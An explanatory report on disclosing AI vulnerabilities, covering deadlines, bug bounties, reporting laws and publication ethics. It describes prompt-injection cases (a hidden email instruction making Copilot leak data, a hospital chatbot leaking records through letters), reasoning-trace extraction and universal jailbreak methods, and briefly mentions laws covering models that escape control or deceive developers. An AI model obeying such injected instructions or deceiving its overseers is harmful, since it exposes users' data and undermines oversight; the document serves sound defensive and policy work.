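A prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot took more than 90 days to fix. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak a company's internal data without anyone clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and Aim Labs published in June. If Aim Labs had kept to a 90-day deadline, it would have published in April, while customers were still vulnerable and could do little about it.

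In the third case, a researcher called Green told several providers in May 2026 about a weakness in how they protect reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer and that providers hide from users. By Green's account, the providers didn't acknowledge any security implications. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes a later report, in which the research team sent them full technical details and the early results of a scan of public datasets. The team's extraction work had turned up 182 credentials, such as passwords, and 367 pieces of personal information. All the providers acknowledged receiving this report, and afterwards the team could no longer carry out the attacks.

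The evidence of harm probably helped persuade the providers, though they may have been working on a fix already. Collecting it also meant extracting hundreds of real secrets, which is hard to reconcile with the advice to stop at the first one. A smaller sample might have been as persuasive. The team kept the data in an isolated environment and alerted the platforms that hosted the datasets.

### The argument over 90 days

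An embargo protects people only from attackers who don't already know about the flaw. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked whether people should presume that AI systems are vulnerable, which would make private reports unnecessary. The idea is somewhat persuasive for jailbreaks, since everybody knows that models have them, but an embargo can still keep a working jailbreak from attackers who haven't found it.

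The usual compromise in software is a 90-day deadline. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for bugs in widely used software, adopted a version in 2021 that gave companies 90 days to fix a bug and users another 30 to install the patch. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that the aim was to encourage faster patching while leaving time for the patch to reach people. A deadline also stops a company from keeping a finder quiet indefinitely. There is nothing special about 90 days, and the deadline works only if the flaw is likely to stay secret that long.

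If an attacker has a 5% chance each month of finding the same flaw, the chance over a three-month embargo is 14%, which may be worth accepting to allow time for a well-tested fix. If the monthly chance is 30%, the total is 66%, so an attacker will probably find the flaw while the people it could hurt still don't know about it.

That monthly chance seems to be rising. Google gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also describes more frequent rediscovery as models improve. Neither company measures what criminals find, though criminals can use many of the same tools. Google's figure is also a count, so some of the increase may just reflect more people sending reports.

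### Shorter deadlines in November 2026

Project Zero and Anthropic both changed their rules that month:

| | Anthropic, old | Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and critical severity | 90 days | 30 days | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| Everything else | 90 days | 45 days | The same |
| Bugs that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
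| Wait after a patch before giving full details | 45 days | 30 days | None beyond the deadline |

Anthropic's deadlines apply to bugs it finds in other people's software, mostly with its own models, and don't commit it to fixing a flaw in Claude within 30 days. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* generally doesn't cover outsiders' reports about Anthropic's own systems, which fall under the separate policy with the two reporting channels. The change is therefore evidence that norms in software security are moving, but it is only indirectly useful to someone who has found a jailbreak.

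The two organisations disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. Project Zero uses one deadline for everything it reports because, in Silvanovich's view, severity has no effect on how likely attackers are to find a bug. That's true, but severity does affect how much damage they do with it. Publishing too early also does more harm when the bug is severe, so it isn't obvious that the worst bugs should have the shortest deadlines. They should if the deadline makes companies work faster.

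Early figures give some reason for doubt. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. Many of the reports may have been recent, so this isn't a failure rate. But some serious bugs had passed the old 90-day limit without a public report, and Anthropic gave their maintainers another 30 days. A deadline puts little pressure on anyone if the finder doesn't enforce it. Garrity had earlier counted ten overdue findings in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* and complained that the policy's many exceptions sent mixed messages.

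Critics also worry about the people doing the repairs, who are often volunteers. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, expects that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". Companies that Project Zero consulted warned that staff may fix a bug that has a deadline before a worse one that doesn't. They also said that a company with no hope of meeting a deadline might stop trying, which is partly why Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages. Anthropic suggests patches where it can, and agrees on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports.

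### When the fix means retraining

Repairs that require retraining the model may take longer than 30 or even 90 days. Both organisations allow extra time for slow software repairs. Anthropic negotiates a schedule for critical infrastructure and for flaws in internet standards. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lists five exceptions in 12 years, including Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

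A model that needs retraining is like a faulty processor in that its maker can't repair it quickly but can often limit the damage in the meantime. OpenAI and Google did this by changing their APIs, and Anthropic did it with its new classifier for Fable 5.

A finder can ask for two dates, an early one for reducing the danger and a later one for the permanent repair. If retraining will take a year, that explains a late permanent repair, but not the lack of a filter in the meantime. The finder has good reason to wait longer if the developer is making visible progress and others are unlikely to discover the attack. If anyone could find it by rewording a question, a long embargo protects very few people, however expensive retraining is.

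### Agreeing a date and dealing with silence

The student should propose a publication date in her first message, because it's harder to introduce one after a disagreement has begun. She should also read any secrecy agreement before accepting it, since it could prevent her from choosing the date. If the hospital asks for more time, she can follow Anthropic's practice of considering a 14-day extension when the other side is engaged and making progress. Unlike a single six-month extension, short extensions let her check on that progress each time.

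When a flaw affects several developers, the researcher should give them all the same disclosure date, so that the first to announce a fix doesn't expose the others. If the details leak early, she should tell all of them the same day. Project Zero may publish as soon as somebody else has, but she might first give an affected hospital a few hours to disconnect its records from the system.

If nobody answers within a week, she can try another route, such as the hospital's privacy officer or a named engineer at the developer. Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days of silence, down from 30, and 15 days is a reasonable limit for her too. CERT/CC accepts reports about any company's systems and is harder to ignore than a student. For exposed medical records, she could also go to the data protection regulator, which can order the hospital to act. She shouldn't send the hidden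 instruction to a journalist to prove her point, because the journalist doesn't need to know how the attack works to report that the hospital has ignored a warning for two weeks.

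## Receiving reports and acting on them

The student's report about the leaking chatbot reaches the hospital on 5 November. From then on, the people who receive it have most of the duties. She can judge their work only by the replies she gets, how the chatbot behaves and what the hospital publishes.

| Step | What the hospital should do | What failure looks like to the finder |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Publish an address for reports that someone reads every day | She can't find one, or her message bounces |
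| Acknowledgement | Reply within two days and name a contact | She gets only an automated reply |
| Triage | Reproduce the attack, rate it and tell her the result | The hospital closes her report without explaining what it tried |
| Interim measure and fix | Cut the chatbot off from other patients' records, then repair the way it handles letters | The attack still works, or works again after a small change in wording |
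| Notice to users | Tell the patients whose records leaked and the staff who rely on the chatbot | Patients first hear of the leak when she publishes |
| Notice to other companies | Pass the report to the model's developer and any affected supplier | Another hospital suffers the same leak months later |
| Credit | Name her, if she wants that | The hospital announces the flaw as its own discovery |
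| Public record | Publish what went wrong, with dates | The chatbot changes and nobody explains why |

If she hears nothing for the first few weeks, she may not be able to tell whether the hospital has lost her report, disbelieved it or started on a fix without telling her. The hospital could clear this up with a short weekly message, which would also make her less likely to take the problem to a higher authority.

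The reporting channel can be simple. A website can host a small text file, security.txt, with contact details for reports. Anthropic's file links to a reporting form and a disclosure policy, and it has an expiry date, so a finder can see whether anyone still maintains it. A hospital could manage with an email address, as long as whoever reads the messages can reach someone with the power to disconnect the chatbot that evening. OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams pass reports to each other, so a finder who chooses the wrong channel doesn't have to start again.

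Analysts who can't reproduce an attack should tell the finder how many times they tried, when, and on which version of the model. The student asked for about 50 attempts in her report, so she would see if they had stopped at ten.

Before changing anything, the hospital should save its logs and search them for other letters with hidden instructions. Only the hospital can find out whether someone used the attack before the student did, and therefore which patients need to know. The developer should warn its other customers whose chatbots read uploaded documents. It can describe the danger and the remedy without including the hidden instruction. It should send this warning even if it has already fixed the flaw on its own servers, because customers' data may have leaked earlier.

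### A survey of 264 AI companies

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how AI companies handle the first of these steps. (Its figures for silent and restrictive companies appeared earlier, under the title of a previous version.) The researchers took 264 companies from product lists by the research firm Gartner and looked for a way to report a flaw to each, using security.txt files, bounty platforms, search engines and the companies' own sites. They sorted the policies' contents into 15 elements, such as scope and rewards, and analysed the passages on AI in more detail. Two of them separately classified the same 100 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

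They found no channel at 96 companies, or 36%. About 40% of the companies ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without rewards, and 21 companies offered only a contact address. Just 48 policies mentioned AI flaws at all. Those 48 didn't agree about what to accept:

| Kind of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
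| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the companies mostly accept flaws that expose their customers' data or their own trade secrets, and are more likely to exclude flaws that harm someone else. One reason Google gives for excluding jailbreaks is that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Other users' sessions are unaffected, but the person a jailbreak hurts is usually outside the conversation. Other companies told finders that the behaviour was expected, had no measurable effect on security or couldn't be reproduced consistently.

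Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these companies, yet only about 5% of companies accept reports of such problems. The real gap could be smaller, because the incident database relies heavily on the news media, which may report a racist chatbot more readily than a stolen model.

A company may still act on reports about AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention AI. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has no mention of AI in its policy, but it patched a prompt injection that let attackers run their own code. The researchers also couldn't see the terms of private bounties, and they last collected policy changes in August 2025.

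### Changes to bounties in 2026

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's AI agent, but only if they work at least 50% of the time. This threshold, which doesn't apply to the programme's other categories, spares staff from investigating flukes, but it is a poor measure of danger because an attacker can try more than once. The student's attack, at 12%, would not qualify. A developer may reasonably decline to pay for a flaw like that but should still fix it.

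General jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI gives the examples of getting a model to be rude or to repeat information that a search engine would find. For more dangerous jailbreaks, finders have to look at separate programmes:

| | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, biology | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it accepts | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set challenge | Universal jailbreaks that answer a set of harmful questions | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 |
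| Who can take part | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Reward | $50,000 | Up to $35,000 | None |
| Secrecy agreement | Yes | Yes, even for jailbreaks it has fixed | No |

OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward in July and made the biology programme permanent. AI Frontiers describes Anthropic's cyber programme as markedly more open than usual. It reports that finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. In these three programmes, finders have to choose between being paid and being free to discuss what they found.

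A critical software bug in one of OpenAI's main products can earn up to $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). That is over three times the reward for a universal biology jailbreak, although only an exceptional bug would earn that much.

Google will automatically publish reports submitted to its main bounty programme from 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after fixing the flaw. Finders can stay anonymous and propose edits. Google hopes that other companies will do the same for all rewarded reports. This will create a useful record of serious flaws that Google accepted and repaired, but it won't include the reports Google rejected. Few jailbreaks are likely to appear, because Google sends reports about harmful content elsewhere.

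### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's criticism

In August 2026 Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argued in AI Frontiers that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety non-profit, and Gleave runs FAR.AI. Some of their claims rest on documents that anyone can check, and others on their own experience:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
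| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes | The companies' policies |
| Secrecy agreements can silence finders indefinitely | Anthropic's and OpenAI's programme terms |
| Developers grade jailbreaks by rubrics that finders can't see | The programmes' terms |
| A report to a general safety address can go unanswered | Barton-Cooper's own experience with SpaceXAI |
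| Finders need personal contacts to get a developer's attention | Their own experience |
| Developers dispute severity, set their own schedules for fixes and don't guarantee to act | Gleave's experience at FAR.AI |
| Google's in-product feedback doesn't suit serious reports | Their own trial of it |
| Fear of lawsuits may lead developers to ignore reports | Legal scholars' warnings and OpenAI's support for a bill to limit liability, which it later withdrew |

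The SpaceXAI case is the most worrying. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the company a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. SpaceXAI could have acted on the report without telling him, but he had no way of knowing whether it had. One case can't show how often companies respond this way.

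Barton-Cooper and Gleave somewhat overstate the lack of channels when they write that there is no safe way to disclose a jailbreak outside the bounties. Anthropic's general disclosure policy lists an address for jailbreaks, and SpaceXAI had an address too. Piao and colleagues found eight companies, including OpenAI, that left AI problems out of their bounties but accepted reports another way.

The argument about liability is plausible but has the least evidence. Nobody has shown that a developer ignored a report for this reason. Silence also gives a developer little legal protection, because the finder keeps a copy of the report and a court may look unfavorably on a company that never answered a warning.

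Their criticism of secrecy is easier to confirm. Participants in Anthropic's biology programme may not disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent, even after it is fixed, while Anthropic may use and publish their submissions indefinitely. Yet in its general policy, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in several companies' services to report it to each of them. Anyone joining the biology programme should therefore ask before signing whether they may warn other developers, and Anthropic should agree in advance that they may.

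### Why developers limit scope and publication

Developers have good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret until they fix it, since a terrorist could use it the same day. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. Even after a fix, the same prompts may work on a competitor's model or on an open-weight model that nobody can recall. That justifies keeping the prompts private for longer, but not stopping a finder from saying, a year later, that she found a universal jailbreak and the company took three weeks to fix it.

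A second reason is the number of reports. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private programme in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Filtering helps, but it can discard real reports. If a team gets 1,000 reports, of which 20 are real, a filter that discards 90% of the worthless ones and 10% of the real ones leaves 116 to read but throws away two real ones. If the team then rechecked 50 of the 884 discarded reports at random, it would have only about an 11% chance of finding at least one of them.

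A better policy would let finders ask for a second look if they supply new evidence, such as a success rate over more attempts. People who have found real flaws can usually produce that. OpenAI has also started paying more for high-quality reports, and its engineers use its models to reproduce bugs, which should reduce the work of checking each report.

Some flaws also have no separate fix. Developers can't fix jailbreaks in general, for example, the way they can fix a specific software vulnerability. Researchers from the security company Hacktron AI got into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and OpenAI's private code through a vulnerability in the software behind the company's forum. Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* reports that OpenAI reviewed its security and fixed the vulnerabilities. OpenAI will consider flaws outside its listed categories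 if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's quick repair of Fable 5 supports this claim, but the UK's AI Security Institute kept finding new jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 as OpenAI blocked the old ones. Developers can therefore often fix a particular jailbreak but not the underlying weakness, so they have reason to accept reports and to expect more of them.

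Developers could also separate the dangerous cases from the rest. Transluce, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, does this in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It gives developers advance notice of ordinary security vulnerabilities and of the most severe weaknesses in safeguards, including universal jailbreaks. Most other problems with a model's behaviour fall into a separate category. A developer with a similar rule could keep reports of rude chatbots out of its security queue while still accepting a report that a model gave instructions for a chemical weapon.

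### Proposals for an independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now:

1. Limit secrecy agreements to full prompts and harmful answers, and let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Finders should also be free to tell governments and other affected developers.
2. Publish the rubric for grading severity, and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals. If the company overrides the expert, its leaders should have to sign off, and the override should count in published statistics.
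3. Accept reports all year round and about many kinds of harm.
4. Regularly share jailbreaks and defences with other developers.

In the longer term they propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation to do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software vulnerabilities. It would check who the finders are, grade their reports, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, and set a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund financed by developers, and report how long each model took to fix.

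This would help finders like Barton-Cooper most, because a company is less likely to ignore a body that also deals with its competitors and publishes response times. But a clearinghouse that kept every working jailbreak would be a major target for theft. FLARE-AI avoids this by keeping no central copy, but it also has nobody to grade reports or press developers to reply. The clearinghouse could reduce the risk by deleting the prompts once every affected developer has confirmed a fix, and keeping only the ratings and dates.

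Identity checks would keep out some criminals, but also people who need to report anonymously, such as a developer's own employees. Counting reported jailbreaks could also mislead, because a company that welcomes reports will receive more of them and look worse than one that discourages testing. Time to fix is a fairer measure, provided it is counted from when the company receives the report, not when it accepts it.

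### What developers tell each other

Some developers have a private way to warn each other. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information: flaws such as jailbreaks and poisoned data, threats such as attempts to gain access to models, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. They may use this information only for safety and security, for example to test a model or improve its safeguards.

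The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives an early example of such a warning. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped it notify researchers at the other companies. This could save a lot of work for a finder whose jailbreak works on several models. But she has no access to the channel and can't check whether anyone used it for her report, so she should still write to every developer herself.

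There is little public evidence of how much the companies share. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* described the agreement's implementation and use as unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. It didn't report how many jailbreaks members shared, how quickly they shared them, or how many led to a fix, so outsiders can't tell whether companies use the channel often or rarely.

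Another limit is that not every frontier company takes part. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* listed Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants. SpaceXAI wasn't on the list, although its Grok 4.5 was the easiest of four models to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests. The Forum plans to include other frontier companies and to explore sharing information with governments.

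The Frontier Model Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing could trigger a legal duty to report. That concern is fair for early and uncertain findings, but a company that knows of serious harm shouldn't be able to avoid telling the authorities by telling its competitors instead.

### When the law requires notice

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of "products with digital elements", roughly connected devices and software, to report two kinds of event. One is a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, and the other is a severe incident that affects the product's security. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the deadlines:

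- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available or, for a severe incident, within a month of the 72-hour notification.

The reports go to a national incident response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency through a single website. Manufacturers must also tell affected users. The early warning needs few details, so a company can't reasonably wait to understand the cause before sending it.

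Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that the reporting duty covers a vulnerability only if there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it without the system owner's permission, so a finder's report alone doesn't start the reporting deadline. The duty may not cover a chatbot on a website at all. According to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s Reporting Started Last Friday, September 11* (2026), software that people only access remotely isn't necessarily a covered product. An AI assistant that people install on their computers is more likely to be covered, even if the model runs on the developer's servers, because the law also covers remote processing that a product needs in order to work.

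The EU's AI Act imposes two duties to report serious incidents. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report them, normally within 15 days and sooner for deaths and the most widespread harm. This duty will have little practical effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems begin in December 2027. Article 55 already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

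Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law covers catastrophic harm, such as when a model helps with a weapon that kills more than 50 people, and theft of a model's parameters that leads to death or injury. It also covers some cases in which a model escapes control or deceives its developer. New York's RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour deadline, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

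How these laws apply to attacks on models is partly a matter of interpretation, since regulators and courts have had little time to decide. The likely results are these:

| Event | Cyber Resilience Act | EU AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use prompt injection against an assistant installed on people's computers | Probably | Only if it causes a serious incident | Only if the harm is catastrophic |
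| A stranger uses it to read a patient's record through the hospital's web chatbot | Probably not | Possibly, from December 2027 | No |
| A competitor extracts part of a model by querying it | Probably not | Only if it causes a serious incident | Only if someone is hurt as a result |
| A jailbroken frontier model helps someone kill 60 people with a chemical weapon | Probably not | Probably, under Article 55 | Yes |
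| A finder reports a universal jailbreak that nobody has misused | No | No | No |

None of these laws would have required SpaceXAI to tell anyone about Barton-Cooper's report unless someone had already used the jailbreak to cause serious harm. Until such harm occurs, whether other developers or the public hear about such a flaw depends on the company's policy and on what the finder is free to say.

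The hospital has a more immediate duty under data protection law. In Britain and the EU, an organisation must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The student's proof used an invented detail, so it didn't breach anyone's data. But if the logs show that a real patient's record went to a stranger, the hospital should contact the regulator and the patient without waiting for the model's developer to find the cause.

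## Publishing attack research

The student who found the leak in the hospital's triage chatbot plans to publish on 3 February. Even if the hospital has fixed the flaw by then, other hospitals may run chatbots with the same weakness, so she still has to decide how much to reveal. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* warns that security research can help malicious people by disclosing tools, methods or vulnerabilities. She can publish only part of what she knows.

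### Five things to release or withhold

| What she could release | What defenders gain | What attackers gain | When withholding is reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw's existence: some chatbots leak records when they read uploaded letters | Other hospitals and their patients know to be careful | A hint about where to look | During the embargo |
| The general method: the letter contains a hidden instruction | They can look for the weakness in their own systems and design defences | Skilled attackers can rebuild the attack | Until the main affected systems have some protection |
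| The exact wording of the instruction | They can check whether a fix works | Anyone can copy it | While it still works on systems that people use |
| Code that writes and tests new letters | They can test many systems and compare defences | New attacks after every fix, with little skill | When unskilled people could do severe harm with it |
| Harmful outputs, such as a patient's file or, in other studies, instructions for a weapon | Hardly anything beyond proof | The harmful material itself | Almost always |

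The exact wording of an attack is often harmless once developers have blocked it, but code that searches for new wordings can stay dangerous for years. An author who withholds her prompts but releases the program that produced them may therefore be publishing the more dangerous of the two. A paper, like a report to the developer, should leave out stolen medical records and recipes for poison, because no patch can make them harmless.

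People disagree most about whether to publish attack code. Lent and colleagues want researchers to release it when appropriate. They argue that criminals will always find time to rebuild an attack from a paper, while defenders are too busy to do the same. They cite a finding by the security company Rapid7 that attackers were using more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. That is a reason to help defenders move faster, but also to wait for a fix before publishing anything.

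The claim that attackers will always rebuild an attack is more plausible for a criminal gang than for a bored teenager. Still, withholding code protects people less than it used to, since *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes software that turns published attack research into working tests. Authors could also give code only to people who ask for it and accept restrictions, as ACM advised the fictional medical researcher Quinn. This takes time and favours applicants from universities the author knows. Lent and colleagues add that an author who finds her code too dangerous to release should explain why and consider whether to publish the attack at all.

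### What 80 papers on language technology reported

Lent and colleagues also examined what researchers do in practice. They selected 80 peer-reviewed papers from the ACL Anthology, the main online library for natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. They searched for "security" together with terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion", but left out "attack" and "defense" so as not to influence the results. Sixty of the papers date from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024.

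For each paper they looked for an ethics section, then checked other likely places such as the conclusion and limitations, and finally searched the whole text for words like "ethics". They looked for mentions of misuse and coordinated disclosure in a similar way, and followed links to code to see whether there was anything there. These were the main results:

- 41 papers, or 51%, didn't discuss ethics at all.
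- 37% mentioned that somebody could misuse the work.
- None declared that the authors had carried out coordinated disclosure.
- 36% had no usable code, because there was no link, the link was broken or the repository was empty.

The papers also disagreed about whether the research could do harm. Some that proposed defences claimed to carry no risk, while another warned that attackers could study its defence to get around it.

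The sample covers the field reasonably well, since it includes about a third of the roughly 200 security papers that Lent and colleagues found at the main NLP venues. But the absence of disclosure is less alarming than it sounds, because many of the papers attacked models that the researchers had trained themselves, so there was nobody to notify. Others attacked BERT and RoBERTa, language models that Google and Facebook released in 2018 and 2019. Lent and colleagues reply that people still use both, so the researchers could have told the companies. That's true, although the companies couldn't have repaired copies that people had already downloaded.

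A fairer measure would count only papers on attacks against models that somebody still maintained. If there were ten of these, and a quarter of such papers normally declared disclosure, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of the ten did, so the result would only be suggestive. Some authors may also have told a company without reporting it in the paper. The clearest failing is that the papers on attacks against proprietary models, such as OpenAI's, included no statement of whether the authors had told anyone.

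### How security papers compare

Sri Ramulu and colleagues also counted how many of their 1,154 security papers, from four conferences, discussed ethics or disclosure.

| | NLP papers, 2019–2024 | Security papers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 80 | 1,154 |
| No discussion of ethics | 51% | 73% |
| Mention disclosing a vulnerability | None | 22% |

The NLP papers discussed ethics more often than the security papers, but none of the 80 reported telling anyone about a flaw. At the security papers' rate, about 18 would have. The comparison is rough because the security papers cover every topic in the field, and most of those that did not discuss ethics were theoretical or proposed better designs or ways to detect vulnerabilities.

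Perhaps authors write about whatever the conference or an ethics board asks about. Three of the four security conferences stated their expectations on disclosure in their 2024 calls for papers, while the NLP checklist covers research ethics, societal impact and reproducibility. Ethics boards usually have to approve research on human subjects, and 102 of the 116 security papers that involved human subjects discussed ethics, compared with about 21% of the other security papers. If this explanation is right, conferences could change what authors report by asking different questions.

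### What the main venues require

USENIX required authors submitting to its 2026 security conference to include an ethics appendix justifying both doing the research and publishing it. It reminded them that finished work is sometimes best left unpublished. It also expected them to report a vulnerability as soon as they discovered it and to name whoever they had told. It could reject a paper if its authors had delayed reporting without a convincing reason.

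USENIX's July 2026 *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* makes the ethics appendix optional for 2027, though still "strongly encouraged". Reviewers will still judge the ethics of every paper and can recommend rejection. An appendix on code and data remains compulsory, so authors have to explain why they are withholding an attack tool but not why they are releasing one, which is the wrong way round for a dangerous tool.

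USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason to keep code from the public, and asks authors to show it to the reviewers in confidence if they can. USENIX Security's *Submission instructions* for 2026 required authors to share the code or give up publication if their reasons didn't persuade the reviewers. A student who needs the publication to graduate might therefore release code she believes is unsafe.

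Other venues have weaker or different requirements. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) strongly encourages authors to share code but doesn't require it. ACM CCS follows the 2026 USENIX ethics policy. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist on responsible research. Its ethics reviewers mostly suggest ways to reduce harm, and NeurIPS (2026) says it rarely rejects papers for gross violations of its code of ethics. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for the main NLP conferences, requires a checklist and a discussion of possible benefits, harms and limitations.

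Venues also publish on different timetables. IEEE S&P publishes a paper as soon as the authors deliver the final version, which is due within a month of acceptance, so anyone still under an embargo should settle the date with the developer before submitting. USENIX lets authors ask it to hold a paper until the conference opens, which could delay papers accepted in the first round for 2027 by nearly seven months.

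### What reviewers can and can't check

Reviewers can check whether a paper has an ethics statement, run the code and ask the authors whom they told about the attack. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers about how ethics review works. At USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and NDSS, reviewers flag papers that worry them. One or two members of an ethics committee then read each flagged paper, question its authors and make a recommendation, and the conference's chairs make the final decision.

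By then the researchers have already done the experiment, so the committee can block the paper but can't prevent the study. The committee may never see a paper if reviewers interested only in the technical work don't flag it, and one interviewee suggested checking papers at random. Reviewers can't easily confirm that a company received a report, because the authors are anonymous and the submission is confidential. Confidentiality also stops reviewers from warning the company themselves, a dilemma that Kohno and colleagues discuss too.

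Rejecting a paper doesn't keep an attack secret. USENIX allows authors to post their papers online during review, and one interviewee had seen a leading conference accept a paper that another had rejected on ethical grounds. Rejection can still discourage researchers who care about their careers, but the main protection has to come from authors before they post anything.

### Boilerplate and informative ethics statements

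A compulsory ethics statement can become a formality. When USENIX first required one, for 2025, it rejected over 20% of first-round submissions, mainly because they lacked an ethics section, according to Hantke and colleagues. Two junior researchers told Hantke's team that they had copied text from other papers or had a language model write it. The result might read: "We followed established ethical guidelines. Our attack is intended only to raise awareness of a security risk." This would suit almost any attack because it doesn't identify the guidelines, who might get hurt or what the researchers did to address that risk.

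Sri Ramulu and colleagues wrote a much better statement about their own study. They saw that their data could be used to shame colleagues whose past decisions now look wrong, so they didn't publish all of it. A junior researcher conducted the interviews, and senior authors stayed away from all but two in case an interviewee might someday need a recommendation from them. A senior author attended those two, but the researchers explain that the interviewees were even more senior. They also acknowledge that describing current practice could still encourage researchers to do no more than comply with it.

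Because the statement is specific, readers can disagree with it. They might object that the papers are public, so withholding the data makes the results harder to check but doesn't stop anyone from shaming the papers' authors. The student could be equally specific in her paper. She could give the dates she told the hospital and the developer, describe what each changed, and explain that she is withholding the letter because she doesn't know how many other chatbots it would still work on.

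### A jailbreak that worked on many models

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their software searched for strings of mostly meaningless text that, when added to a forbidden request, got a model to answer it. They developed the strings on open-weight models, and some also worked on commercial models, including ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

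"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" (2023) appeared after the researchers had told the companies whose commercial models they attacked. They released nearly everything: the method, working code, a collection of harmful requests for testing and some of the attack strings. They were more careful with the models' outputs, and illustrated the attack with plans to destroy humanity that sound alarming but have no practical use. They defended the release by arguing that the technique was simple, that similar ones already existed and that any determined team would have found it.

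The companies could quickly block the published strings, but anyone with the code could find new ones. Within a few months, other researchers showed that a filter for improbable text caught many such strings, because they don't look like ordinary language. Attackers later got past such filters with jailbreaks written in normal sentences. The test requests stayed useful for longer, and researchers have used them to compare many attacks and defences. By 2025, Zhou and colleagues had complained that fixed collections like this one didn't cover every risk regulators care about.

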